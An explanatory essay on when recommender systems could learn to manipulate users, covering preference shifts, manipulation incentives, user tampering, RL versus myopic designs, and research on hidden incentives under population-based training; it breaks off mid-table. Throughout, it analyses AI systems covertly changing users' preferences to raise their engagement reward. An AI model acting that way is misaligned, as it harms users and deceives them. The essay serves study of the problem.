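# When could a recommender system manipulate its users? Policies, available actions and user models

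## What would it mean for a recommender system to manipulate its users?

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as videos, posts, songs, news stories or products, from a larger set and orders them for a user. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) give the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. They consider some such filter necessary because people publish so much each day. Amazon launched the first large, widely known online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social media companies mostly adopted recommenders in the 2010s.

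Critics have blamed recommenders for radicalising people, for political bias and for flooding teenagers with videos about eating disorders. Most of these complaints concern side effects. A narrower worry is that a system scored on its users' behaviour might change those users because doing so raises its score. To judge that worry, we need to know something about how a recommender picks what to show, and we need a definition of manipulation that fits software.

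### How a recommender chooses

Most large recommenders work in the same few stages. Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so a fast, rough step first cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates. A second model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate. The system sorts the candidates by those predictions, makes some adjustments, such as preventing one prolific poster from filling the screen, and shows the top of the list. Then it logs what the user did. The log informs the next predictions and becomes training data when engineers retrain the model.

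The prediction step is relatively simple. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that the best predictors are often the user's own past rate of engagement with similar items and other users' rate of engagement with this one. The method is powerful because of the volume of data. By a rough calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

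The engagement that recommender systems predict is measured user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits. Facebook has ranked posts by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It stopped using click-through rate in 2012, after that measure filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. Companies settle for such measures because they get a response for every item shown. Cunningham writes that executives care most about long-run retention, and that engagement is a means to it. Engagement also does not reliably track what users would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan observe in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. They trace the problem to the assumption that what people do reveals what they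 want.

Recommendations and responses form a feedback loop, because the log of past responses shapes the next recommendations, which in turn shape the next responses. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe the same cycle in their survey of the field, in which the system recommends from the interaction history, collects feedback and recommends again. A feedback loop can move a user far from where she began even if no part of the system was directed at that outcome, which complicates arguments about manipulation by recommenders.

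### Russell's claim

The best-known version of this worry comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He thinks they do this by changing the user rather than by looking for items that the user likes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff, 2021).

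A recommender can get more clicks from users whose interests are easier to predict. If a reader's interest on a given day is equally likely to fall on any of ten topics, the best possible guess is right one time in ten. If the same reader cared about only one topic, the guess would be right every time. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so an algorithm that learns to modify "the user's mind" could gain more reward by pushing users towards the extremes. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

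The passage packs several claims together. Recommendations change people; a click-maximising system would gain by changing them; deployed algorithms have already learned to do so; and the results are visible in world politics. One can accept the second and doubt the third, which is roughly where zdgroff ends up. Making people more predictable looks hard, and any gain from it might vanish in the noise, or beside the much larger gain from showing people what they already click on. (If people simply like to click on extreme content, a system will serve it without any scheme to change them.)

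On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. Even on TikTok, the figure was only a little over 5% when the Knight First Amendment Institute published its essay. A system could therefore gain a lot from making its users more predictable, but the low rates are also some evidence against the view that recommenders have already done so.

Micah Carroll, who studies the problem at Berkeley, said in a talk at Cambridge that many recommenders had switched to optimising long-term engagement through methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. Theory shows that this creates incentives to manipulate. In *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) treated it as an open question whether recommendations are strong enough to manipulate anyone, and whether real systems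 will act on the incentives.

### Shift, incentive and tampering

Suppose Dana opens a video app every evening to watch cooking clips. She watches pasta clips for six minutes a night. She has no interest in bread, so at first she would watch a long series on sourdough baking for only two minutes a night. But after five evenings of it, she would be hooked and would watch fifteen minutes a night.

A **preference shift** is any change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed, whatever the reason it was shown. Suppose the app shows Dana sourdough by chance, or because similar users clicked on it, and she takes up baking. Her preferences have shifted, but the shift alone doesn't show why the app recommended sourdough. zdgroff notes that telling someone about a channel she had never heard of may change her clicks without changing her tastes. A click log will rarely show the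 difference.

A system has a **manipulation incentive** when it would score higher on its objective by changing its users. Suppose the app's objective is Dana's total watch time over thirty evenings. Recommending pasta every night yields 180 minutes, at six minutes a night. Recommending sourdough every night yields 385, because Dana watches two minutes a night for the first five nights and fifteen a night after that. The incentive comes from the objective and Dana's susceptibility, so it exists before the system has learned anything and remains even if the system never finds the better strategy. If the objective were only tonight's watch time, pasta would yield six minutes and sourdough two, and the system would have no incentive to change Dana.

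**User tampering** means recommending something different from what the system would recommend if its recommendations could not change the user's later preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) introduced the term and defined it formally in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. If Dana's tastes could not change, the same training process would produce a system that recommends pasta to her every night. If the app instead recommends sourdough on Monday because of how that will change her tastes by Saturday, it is tampering with her. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that even if a system could learn to tamper, the trained system will not necessarily do so.

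Preference shifts, incentives and tampering each require different evidence. To establish a preference shift, researchers compare people who saw different recommendations. They can work out an incentive from the system's objective and how people respond, without examining a trained system. To establish tampering, they must compare what a particular system learned with what it would have learned if its users could not be changed. For example, a finding that heavy users of a feed grew more partisan would at most establish a preference shift.

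### When is influence manipulation?

Even if Dana is delighted with her bread, the app may have manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, even between humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the competing definitions around four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Their notion of incentive is close to the one above. A behaviour has an incentive behind it if it increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that the system receives in training. To find incentives, they recommend causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with separate kinds of node for the system's decisions, the state of the world and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's preferences, the system can raise its reward by influencing those preferences. An incentive doesn't guarantee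 manipulation, because the system may lack the data, training or capacity to learn it, or training may converge on a decent strategy when a better one exists. An incentive is also not strictly required, since a system with random settings could, with a tiny probability, be manipulative to any degree.

Carroll and colleagues define intent narrowly, without making any claim about minds or moral status. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as carrying out a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while trying things at random. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent. One approach they discuss is to test whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition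 of user tampering uses almost the same test, with the influence on preferences removed, so it can stand in for intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. It separates manipulation from persuasion, where she knows what is going on and agrees to it, and from coercion, where she knows but does not agree. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which deals with chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Recommenders probably meet some version of this test by default. Dana, for example, knows that the app wants her attention but has no idea why it showed her sourdough on Monday. The test therefore does little to distinguish one recommender from another. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses incentive, intent and covertness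 to interpret the Act's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

Judging whether a recommender has harmed a user requires a baseline. One option is to count every significant change from the user's initial state as manipulation. Zhu and Qin (2022) use the word in this broad sense, and they found that a high click-through rate could come from prompting users to choose documents they had not initially favoured. Carroll and colleagues object that people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. A tutoring system that orders maths exercises would be useless if it did not change its students' beliefs. The alternative is to compare the user with how she would have developed without the recommender. The result would then depend on whether the recommender is replaced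 by a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's app or no app at all, and choosing among these is partly a political decision.

Incentive and intent matter most in deciding whether a recommender could come to change its users because the change increases its reward. Harm determines how much anyone should mind. The arithmetic for Dana would be the same with outrage in place of sourdough, which is a good reason to work out the mechanism before arguing about how to judge it.

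### What the system would need to be able to do

To manipulate a user, a recommender system seems to need a suitable policy, enough influence and enough knowledge of that user. This is only one way to divide the problem, and each of these capabilities may be less necessary than it looks.

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed into its next action, and the policy space is the set of policies that its design and training could produce. That space must contain multi-step plans, in which early recommendations improve the system's results only through later ones. The sourdough campaign trails pasta for a week and overtakes it on the eighth evening, so a system with a shorter horizon (the number of future steps that count in its objective) would score higher by recommending pasta. The policy need not represent the plan explicitly. A rule such as "Show bread to newcomers,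 and more bread to those who finish an episode" would be enough. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the general point with addiction, which no recommender can cause in a single step but a capable one might cause over many. They also suspect that one-step incentives explain part of the spread of clickbait and angry posts, so a short horizon does not rule out every kind of manipulation.

The action space, meaning everything the system can do at one step, must include actions strong enough to influence people. An ordinary recommender can only show an item or a bundle of items. If Dana needed three weeks of sourdough to get hooked instead of five evenings, the campaign would earn 177 minutes over the month, less than pasta would earn. Weak actions therefore remove the incentive to manipulate as well as the means. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, finds mixed evidence on existing persuasion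 techniques and no clear example of an easy, scalable way to influence people. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She thinks persuasion is limited mainly by personalised interaction time, which software that converses or generates its own material could supply far more cheaply than people can.

Finally, the system needs a user model detailed enough to target that influence. A user model is the system's internal representation of a user, and it can be anything from a few counters to a learned summary of years of behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. A system that records only the clicks cannot tell them apart, although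 an article on federal politics would probably interest only Alice. How much this limits the system depends on how common susceptible users are. In the sourdough example, the app gains 205 minutes over the month from each user who gets hooked and loses 20 from each one who does not, provided that it goes back to pasta after the fifth night. If fewer than about one user in eleven is like Dana, the app gains minutes overall only if it can identify those users. If more are, it can gain minutes by showing sourdough to everybody, even if it knows almost nothing about any of them.

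## How do content-based recommenders differ from reinforcement-learning recommenders?

In the example of Dana, the sourdough campaign does worse than pasta for a week, then does better. Whether a recommender could arrive at such a plan depends first on whether its training gives credit for later results. Content-based recommenders, which recommend items with features similar to those of items the user liked before, usually aren't trained this way. Reinforcement-learning (RL) recommenders are, since their objective includes later rewards. Two other common designs are collaborative filtering, which draws on more data, and contextual bandits, which run small experiments on users. Both normally ignore how a recommendation changes the user over time.

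### Content-based recommendation

Content-based recommendation grew out of document search. According to the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023), researchers studied it in the 1990s, often calling it information filtering.

The system first describes every item as a list of numbers. For a text, these might stand for its words, with extra weight on words that are common in that text and rare elsewhere. Google's *Content-based filtering*, a teaching page, uses hand-made features for apps in the Google Play store. The system then builds a profile of the user from the features of items she has liked, and scores each new item against that profile. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (2024) gives the score as

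$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \theta(u)^{\top}\phi(i)$$

where $\phi(i)$ lists the features of item $i$ and $\theta(u)$ lists how strongly user $u$ has favoured each feature. The product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose the features are cooking, travel and politics, and Dana has liked a pasta clip (1, 0, 0) and a film about street food in Bangkok (1, 1, 0). Adding the two gives her a profile of (2, 1, 0). A clip about a food market in Hanoi (1, 1, 0) then scores 3, a sourdough clip (1, 0, 0) scores 2, a train journey through Peru (0, 1, 0) scores 1 and an election debate (0, 0, 1) scores 0, so the system recommends the Hanoi clip.

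A content-based recommender picks the item most similar to the user's profile. It needs no data about other users, and *A Survey of Latent Factor Models in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists as an advantage that the method works for new or less popular items. The similarity score doesn't account for how tonight's clip will affect what Dana likes next week. The three features used here also don't distinguish sourdough clips from pasta clips.

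### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering uses other people's responses. In its simplest form, the system finds users whose past ratings resemble Dana's and predicts that she will like what they liked. Another version looks for items with ratings similar to those of items she enjoyed. Both become slow and need a lot of storage when there are many users and items, so bigger systems learn a compact model of the ratings instead.

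The best-known such model is matrix factorisation, which became popular through a contest that Netflix ran, according to *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2012). It gives each user a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item a list $q_i$, and in its basic form it picks the lists that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)} \left(r_{ui} - p_u^{\top} q_i\right)^2$$

over all the ratings $r_{ui}$ in the log, usually with a penalty on large values. It then computes $p_u^{\top} q_i$ for the items that Dana has not seen and shows her the highest.

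This score has the same form as the content-based one, but nobody decides in advance what the entries mean. If people who finish pasta clips also tend to finish sourdough clips, the two kinds of clip will end up with similar lists even though nobody labelled either as food.

A content-based recommender is trained to predict past responses accurately. If the log of responses is fixed, the model cannot lower its error by changing users, because their responses are already recorded. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) treat this as the case where a model has no incentive to influence the data. They add that the incentive often returns in practice, for example in online learning, where a model keeps training on data that its own outputs have affected. Most recommenders are more like this second case, since engineers retrain them on logs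 that include responses to their earlier recommendations.

### Contextual bandits

A system that has never shown Dana a bread clip has little evidence about whether she would like one. A contextual bandit deals with this by sometimes recommending an item in order to find out. (The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts.)

A standard example is LinUCB, from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). Each time a reader arrives, the algorithm takes the features $x_{t,a}$ of every available article $a$ in the current context, computes

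$$p_{t,a} = \hat{\theta}_a^{\top} x_{t,a} + \alpha \sqrt{x_{t,a}^{\top} A_a^{-1} x_{t,a}}$$

and shows the article with the highest total. The first term is the predicted payoff, such as the chance of a click. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_a$ keeps a running tally of the contexts in which the algorithm has shown the article, so the bonus is large when it has rarely tried the article in contexts like this one. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the algorithm explores. After each showing, it updates the tally and the estimate $\hat{\theta}_a$.

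If there is only one feature and it always equals 1, the bonus after $n$ showings is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+n}$. An article that has never been shown gets a bonus of $\alpha$, and one that has been shown 99 times gets $\alpha/10$.

A bandit can look as if it is planning because it gives up clicks now to gain information that could bring more clicks later. LinUCB treats the click rate in a given context as unknown but fixed, so a poor recommendation can lead to more clicks later only by improving the algorithm's estimates. The algorithm cannot represent the possibility that Dana will click more because it has changed her.

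*Deep reinforcement learning in recommender systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes bandits as the mainstream choice for interactive recommendation before deep RL. It also says that bandits cannot deal with a changing environment, which is too strong for bandits in general. Krueger and colleagues cite several bandits that drop the assumption of fixed data, including one designed to exploit changes in who uses a service.

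### Reinforcement learning

An RL recommender treats recommendation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The *state* is the system's current record of the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a table of clicks by category over the last hour, six hours, day and so on. An *action* is a recommendation of one item or a bundle. The *reward* is a number computed from engagement, such as one point per click. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. The system starts without these probabilities and has to learn from experience which states tend to follow its recommendations. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

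The system looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a click at the next step counts 0.9 times as much as a click now, and a click ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much. With $\gamma = 0$, only the current click counts.

Chen and colleagues describe the user as the environment and the recommender as the agent. In most uses of RL, the agent's goal is to move the environment into a better state, such as a chess position from which it can win. For a recommender, a "better" state is one in which expected clicks are higher. It can reach that state by learning what the user likes or by changing what the user likes, and the objective rewards both equally.

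It would be hard to remove that ambiguity by hiding Dana's behaviour from the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that without a record of how earlier recommendations fared, an RL algorithm could not learn how its recommendations affect the total reward, and learning this is the reason for using RL.

Carroll described a move towards RL, but *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024), written at Google Research, says that most research and practice still optimises each recommendation to each user separately, ignoring its later effects.

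### The data and the objective are separate choices

"Content-based" describes the data a recommender uses, and "RL" describes its objective, so one system can be both. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention that an action in an RL recommender can be a list of an article's properties, which is also how a content-based system describes items. A news app's engineers could describe every article by topic, tone and length, and train the recommender to maximise clicks over a month. A recommender can also combine data sources. *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques*, for example, builds item features directly into a collaborative filter.

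The distinction that matters for manipulation is between myopic systems, which optimise only the response to the current recommendation, and systems with a longer horizon. An RL system is myopic if its discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.

A long horizon can also be good for users. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a platform with eight users and two creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator leaves if fewer than four users come in any period. A myopic recommender sends each user to their favourite creator, so the second creator leaves and three users lose their favourite. A recommender with a longer horizon would send the second creator one user who only slightly prefers the first, and the second creator would stay. This gives up some immediate satisfaction for later gains without changing anyone's tastes.

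### When does changing the user pay?

Suppose a user clicks on items of type A with probability 0.5 and on items of type B with probability 0.3. Showing her A doesn't change either probability, but each time the system shows her B, her probability of clicking on B rises by 0.1, up to 0.9, whether or not she clicks.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
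| Chance of a click if always B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected clicks so far, always B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Expected clicks so far, always A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Over ten steps, always showing B gets 6.9 clicks and always showing A gets 5.0. The two tie at five steps, and A gets more clicks over any shorter period.

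Most RL systems use a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. If the steps go on for ever, always showing A is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Always showing B starts at 0.3 and gains 0.1 on each of the next six steps, and each gain is permanent, so it is worth

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.1\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^6)}{1-\gamma}$$

B is therefore better when the six powers of $\gamma$ add up to more than 2, which happens once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.69. At $\gamma = 0.5$, A is worth 1.0 and B about 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth 5.0 and B about 7.2.

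An RL system doesn't need to be told that users click B more often the more they see it. Q-learning, a common RL method, estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a user who has reached the ceiling is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ clicks. The showing of B just before that is worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.9$, the one before it $0.7 + 0.9 \times 8.9 = 8.71$, and so on back to about 7.2 for the first. The later clicks therefore raise the value of a recommendation that looked like a mistake when the system made it. But the system has to try B often enough in training to reach the later states, and its record of the user has to show roughly how far her preferences have shifted. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on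 simulated readers whose preferences could change in a similar way, and the system learned to change them.

A myopic system with accurate estimates shows A, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3, and would normally keep showing A however long it runs. But if it happens to show B three times, perhaps while exploring, the user's probability of clicking on B rises to 0.6. If the system's estimates are current, it will then switch to B and stay there, and she will end up clicking on B with probability 0.9, just as she would have with the RL system.

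If it instead averages over every showing of B so far, it will expect a click rate of $(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4$ and go back to A. It would need six chance showings to lift that average above 0.5. Neither three nor six is a large number of showings. A system that picks a type at random one time in ten will show B by chance about once in twenty steps, so three such showings take about sixty steps on average. A myopic system that responds quickly to changes in its users therefore needs fewer chance showings to switch to B than one that responds slowly.

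Both systems shift the user's preferences, but only the RL system shows B because B's click rate will rise. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering by comparing a system's policy with the one it would have in a world where recommendations cannot change preferences. This definition mostly captures the difference between the two systems. If the state includes recent click rates, the rule "show the type with the higher recent click rate" is the same in both worlds, so the myopic system has not tampered. The definition works less well if the system stores its click estimates inside the policy, because the policies in the two worlds then differ and an accidental shift in preferences counts as tampering.

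### Drift without planning

Besides chance showings, a myopic system can influence people through the feedback loop between its recommendations and their responses. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, split this loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The best study Stray and colleagues know of that models all three links, by researchers at DeepMind, does so only in simulation.

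Theorists call such a loop degenerate when it moves a user's interests further and further from where they started. We can see how this happens in a small model. A user's interest in an item has a score $x$, and she clicks on the item with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of a click. Each time she sees the item, her score rises by 0.1 if she clicks and falls by 0.1 if she doesn't.

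At the starting score of 0, the score is equally likely to rise or fall. At 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so the score tends to rise further. At −1, it tends to fall further. A small run of luck in either direction therefore makes further movement in that direction more likely. If she keeps seeing the item forever, her chance of clicking on it will, with probability 1, approach either certainty or zero.

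Even without an objective, a recommender that picked items at random from a fixed catalogue would, given unlimited time, drive a user's interest in every item to one extreme or the other. A myopic recommender that always shows the item she is most likely to click pushes few of her interests far down, because it abandons an item as soon as her interest in it drops below her interest in something untried. But for about one untried item in five, her interest climbs without ever dipping below its starting point. With a large enough supply of untried items, the recommender will eventually find one of these and show nothing else from then on.

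The result requires that the user keeps seeing the same item and that nothing pulls her interest back. A growing catalogue weakens the first condition. If a system picks one item a day at random from a fixed set of ten, each item is shown about a hundred times in a thousand days. If the catalogue also grows by one item a day, each original item is shown fewer than five times on average. The second condition no longer holds if her score also shrinks by 5% at every showing. Her score can then never get beyond 2, where she would click 88% of the time. She may still change a lot, but the loop is no longer degenerate.

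Real people probably have some such limit. Stray and colleagues expect the loop to settle down because many recommenders are designed to diversify what they show, people have limited time, and friends and family influence them too. They find some evidence for each of the three links, but the effects tend to be small or depend on context, and nobody has measured a complete loop with consistent measures. The model shows that drift is possible without planning, but it provides no estimate of how far anyone has drifted.

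It also matters whether the user has changed or only the system's record of her. If the content-based recommender shows Dana only food clips, all her new likes will be for food clips, and her profile will shift further towards food even if she would still enjoy a film about Peru. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study of matrix-factorisation recommenders, distinguishes a filter bubble, which narrows what people see, from an echo chamber, which progressively reinforces their own views. The main risk it describes is that the two could occur together, so that a user who is shown mostly objectionable videos ends up seeking them out. Showing Dana a film about Peru would help to tell whether her tastes have changed or only her profile.

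### How an outer training loop can reward influence

A short horizon can remove a recommender's incentive to change its users, but its recommendations can still change them. Krueger and colleagues found that the incentive can return if another process selects among short-horizon systems.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained on summer data faces a shift when the roads are snowy, but it did not cause that shift. A recommender can cause a shift in its data by changing what its users like or by changing who its users are. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away. Its predictions may then improve, even if nobody's preferences have changed, because the remaining readers are easier to predict.

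In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if that behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *hidden* if the system would not learn the behaviour more often than chance even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would. For the myopic system in the A/B example, the incentive to show B is present but hidden.

Most of the experiments use population-based training as the outer loop, with many copies of a learner training side by side. After a set number of steps, the outer loop scores all the copies, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner may be perfectly myopic, but the outer loop compares scores that already reflect the effects of the learners' earlier actions.

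Krueger and colleagues built two deliberately simple tests in which a learner can accept a small loss now to make later steps easier. In one, the learner repeatedly decides whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that always defects loses half a point per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With $\gamma = 0$, training gives no credit for the next reward, so the learner should defect. In the other test, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero. The most accurate prediction is zero for each, but if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step.

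Ordinary learners almost never cooperated, which counted as a failure, but they often did under population-based training with large populations. Failures became more common with larger populations, which were more likely to contain a learner that cooperated by luck, and with more frequent selection, which gave the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

More surprisingly, the learners sometimes failed even when selection took place after every step, so the outer loop's horizon was no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between a learner's successive actions is enough to cause this. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so it tends to receive the benefit when the procedure scores it. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over the interval, learners failed only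 if the interval was longer than one step.

The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner with no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ ended up cooperating most of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which loses half a point. But the researchers had given it one artificial memory of a bad defection and fixed its starting state, and without that help every run learned to defect. The result is a reason not to treat $\gamma = 0$ as a guarantee, but it is weak evidence that ordinary myopic systems go wrong this way.

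Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and types that are more loyal to the service arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which article the user will choose, and its prediction determines which article appears at the top. Showing that article changes the user type's loyalty in proportion to its interest in the article, and increases its interest in that topic at the expense of other topics. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selecting learners for accuracy every ten steps.

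With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Better predictions alone might explain the faster change, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

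The simulated users could not help changing, since the researchers wrote the influence into the environment, as they stress themselves. What the experiment tests is whether selection increases the change. The pattern held only when user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that small networks under population-based training do not represent current deep RL recommenders. That is fair as a point about RL, but the experiment is more interesting as a warning about systems that are supposed to be myopic. (For a direct comparison of the designs, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set a fixed, a myopic and an RL policy side by side on the same group of users.)

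A company could create an outer loop without any special training software. Suppose it runs five versions of its ranking model for a month, each on a separate group of users, and keeps the one with the best retention. A version that happened to make its users more dependent on the app would have an advantage, even if every model predicted only the next click and nobody at the company wanted that result. The selection would probably be much weaker than in the two simple tests, because failures there needed large populations and frequent rounds, while this company compares only five versions once a month.

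Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner, rather than the one that made a change, benefits from it. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

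In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the change under selection, and it mainly made learning harder for recommenders without selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit that setting, because the copies of the user population diverge and a recommender that does well on one may do badly on the next. A company that tried it would have to keep reassigning users among the versions under test, so it could no longer measure how each version affects people over a month, including whether they are still glad to be using it.

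## How complex a policy does tampering require?

Even when a long horizon makes it worthwhile to change a user, the system still has to find a policy that does so. The policy needs some memory of the user, because the best next recommendation depends on how she has responded so far. It has to start with a recommendation that brings less immediate reward than the best alternative, then gain reward later by recommending whatever she has come to like. Training has to credit the early recommendation for that later reward, since otherwise the recommendation looks like a mistake and is dropped from the policy.

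A policy that tampers with users' preferences can be very short. Suppose a news app's readers lean left or right, and each article from the other side strengthens a reader's preference for her own. The app could show five articles from each side, then eight from the side that got fewer clicks, and from then on only articles from the side that got more. It would have to store only two click counts and the number of articles shown. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simulated recommender that learned a similar policy. It is much less clear that training on real users would produce one.

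### The path through the user's preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Carroll and colleagues recommend for finding incentives. At each step $x$, $S_x$ is the system's record of how its recent recommendations fared, $A_x$ is the recommendation, $R_x$ is the reward, and $\theta_x$ is what the user wants, which the system never observes. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. The next record, $S_{x+1}$, depends on $\theta_x$ as well as on $S_x$ and $A_x$, because two users with identical records can respond differently to the same article.

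One path from recommendation to reward is

$$A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$$

in which the system recommends something, the user responds and the response earns a reward. Designers want the system to use this path. But if recommendations can affect what people want, the diagram also contains

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

in which the recommendation changes the user's preferences, and she then responds differently to the next recommendation.

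A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if that variable lies on a path in the diagram from one of the system's decisions to a reward. This condition is weak because the diagram shows that an influence is possible, but not how large it is or whether it raises the reward. The system has an *instrumental goal* to influence the user's preferences only if it can also increase its expected reward by doing so, which is roughly what a manipulation incentive means.

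The shortest path through the user's changed preferences ends at $R_{x+1}$, one step after the recommendation. If the discount factor is 0, only $R_x$ counts, and no path from $A_x$ to $R_x$ passes through $\theta_{x+1}$. The diagram therefore agrees with the A/B example that a perfectly myopic system gains nothing by changing its users. (Path-specific objectives, a proposed safeguard, aim to stop training from rewarding this influence even when the horizon is long.)

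Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define tampering in two senses:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect $\theta_t$ for at least one $t$.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is some state $s_t$ in which $\pi(s_t) \neq \pi'(s_t)$. Here $\pi$ is the policy it actually learned, and $\pi'$ is the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where $A_t$ has no effect on $\theta_{t+1}$.

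The definition of exploitation is met if the policies differ in a single state. Two training runs in the same world will usually differ somewhere, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report small variations between their runs. Read literally, the definition would count this noise as tampering. To apply it, one would have to train many policies in each world and check whether policies from different worlds differ more than policies from the same world.

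Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as "transition tampering" rather than as the system corrupting its own reward, because the reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and tampering doesn't change it. The user is part of the environment, and tampering changes how that environment responds to the system's actions.

### A simulation with three news sources

To test whether a system would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a reader 30 articles, one at a time. Each article comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five readers start with these probabilities of clicking:

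| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
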